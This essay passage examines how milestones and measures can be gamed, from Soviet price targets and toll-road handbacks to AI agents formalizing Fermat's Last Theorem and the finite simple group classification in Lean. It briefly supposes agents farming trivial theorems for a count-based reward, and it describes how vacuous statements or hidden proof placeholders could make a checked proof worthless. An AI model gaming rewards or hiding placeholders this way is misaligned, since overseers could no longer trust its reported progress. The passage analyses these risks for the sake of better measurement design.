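Frequent revision can bring back the ratchet effect. Even Weitzman's bonus rule for honest pledges depended on planners keeping the targets fixed for five years. But a ministry can change what it measures without demanding more from whoever did well last year. For example, if the sea rises, the ministry can move the planting strip uphill and keep the number of seedlings the same.

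Revision also fails when the people in charge of it want to protect their record, as when Soviet officials limited corrections to their "unchanged" prices. Publishing the old measure beside the new one for several years would make it harder to hide a decline by changing the definition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on updating a proxy implies that none of this helps if the damage happens faster than the reviews.

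### Scoring what a stage leaves behind

In the ten-stage model, even a short-sighted manager chose the best plan when the milestone gave the right credit for the program's foundations. Some contracts for privately run toll roads similarly require the company to return the road with a minimum number of years of life left in its surface, and the government may hold back money near the end of the contract to cover repairs. Without such a clause, the company would have little reason to resurface a road it was about to give up.

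Software has no equally obvious measure of condition. Manheim suggests ratings by fellow programmers, who would not reward quick, sloppy work that makes a system hard to maintain. Such ratings take time, and people may flatter their raters or mark down their rivals. A manager could instead give the finished code to another programmer or AI agent and measure how long a standard change takes.

Managers should test whether a measure of condition predicts later results before they tie payment to it, even if it seems plausible. SlopCodeBench's measure of tangled code barely predicted whether agents would pass the next checkpoint. Managers should also inspect without notice, because a contractor who knows the date can neglect a road for years and patch it the month before.

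### Milestones that add up

A mathematical proof is a long chain of steps, and one bad step can invalidate everything after it. If each of 29,500 intermediate theorems had a 99.99% chance of being right, and errors were independent, the chance that all were right would be only about 5%. Mathematicians reduce this risk by reading one another's work, but that can take years.

The program to classify the finite simple groups lasted decades. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote roughly 15,000 pages to prove that their list of these building blocks was complete. Remmert and Waldecker discuss the roles of trust and consensus in this effort in *Big mathematics*. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), mathematicians declared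 the proof finished in 1983, but a gap remained until another 1,221 pages filled it in 2004.

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI agents can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Once Lean has accepted a lemma (a theorem used as a step toward a larger one), any later proof can rely on it using only its statement, so each stage of the work passes on exactly what Lean has verified. A clumsy proof may be slow to check, but it does not weaken later proofs, whereas clumsy code can get in the way of every later change.

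AI agents used Lean for two very large projects in 2026:

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Anthropic | Axiom Math |
| Time taken | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million |
| Length of the human proof | 129 pages, plus the work it relied on | About 15,000 pages |

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer found a serious gap that took him about a year to repair. Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a version of the proof that Lean could check. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together well.

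The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The agents used the tree to see which statements still needed a proof and which others depended on them, so many agents could work at once without remembering the whole project. They could also search plain-language descriptions of earlier theorems to find ones to reuse. The human lead, Tianyi Peng, gave only occasional instructions, such as which major theorem to finish soon.

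Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed their agents more closely. They began with a blueprint based on 139 papers and books. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows this blueprint as a map of 108 milestones. Huxiu reports that these milestones contained about 380 smaller tasks.

The blueprint came from published work that contained errors. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of them were minor, such as misprints, but that 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Human readers had accepted a published argument from 1986 for 40 years, although it relied on a claim that fails for at least one group. The project had to prove a new result to get around that claim before anything built on the argument could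 pass Lean's checks.

Even here, agents could meet milestones without making progress. Claude's agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof used 29,500 of them, though the other 800 were also correct. If Anthropic had rewarded the agents only for the number of theorems, the agents could have proved trivial ones forever. The lemmas contributed to the goal because the map connected them to the final theorem, and the project was finished only when Lean had accepted that theorem too.

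### What the checker does not check

Lean checks that a conclusion follows, but not that it means what its readers think. If someone mistakenly stated Fermat's Last Theorem for values of n that are both greater than 2 and less than 2, the statement would be vacuously true because no such number exists, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

A proof can also assume what it is supposed to prove. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) wrote out the classification of finite simple groups in Lean using a placeholder that lets the writer skip any proof. He used it openly to state the theorem without proving it, but a placeholder hidden in millions of lines would make a proof worthless. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its proof contains no unproved placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the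 proof's final statement matches the one in Lean's main public library.

People can check that statement in a minute because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. They do not have to trust the thousands of definitions in between. If an agent had defined an intermediate object wrongly, the proof might have failed, but the error could not have made a false statement about whole numbers provable.

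The classification needs more human care, because its final statement refers to 16 families of groups of one type and 26 exceptional groups. If "exceptional" were defined loosely enough to cover any group missing from the other lists, the theorem would be trivial. Every definition in a reference library matters, because people may use any of them. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes such a library, a 16-million-line version of a standard reference on algebraic geometry.

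A correct proof may also leave other goals unmet. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's theorem thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's result. The result does show that computers can now check proofs of this size. If the aim was to help people understand why the theorem is true, 13 million lines of code do not replace a good explanation.

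### Which goals can have such milestones?

Milestones can match a goal exactly only if people can write the goal down completely at the start, the parts together guarantee the whole, and each part that has passed stays good while others build on it. Few long programs meet all three conditions, but some software projects come close. Programmers have used proof assistants to show that a C compiler called CompCert translates programs correctly. An agent could build a compiler this way, with each proved stage supporting the next. But a theorem about translating valid programs would not stop a compiler from accepting invalid ones, which was the main fault in the supervised compiler that SpecBench tested. Somebody would have to think of the requirement to reject invalid programs and add it to the written goal.

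In physical engineering, milestones can be partly tied to the goal. A railway builder can test whether a bridge holds the required load, and the next crew can lay track on it without knowing how the first crew worked. But the bridge will age, and a load test cannot show whether people will want to travel on the line in 50 years.

Only small parts of the ministry's goal for the forest meet the conditions. The ministry can measure whether a site is at the right height above the tide and whether a crew planted the right species. But a tree that passes this year's inspection can die next year, and fish may not breed among the roots even if a thousand trees survive. People on the coast may also disagree about what they want from the forest, or change their minds. The ministry has no equivalent of Lean for these parts of the goal, so it will have to keep sending inspectors back to the older stands.
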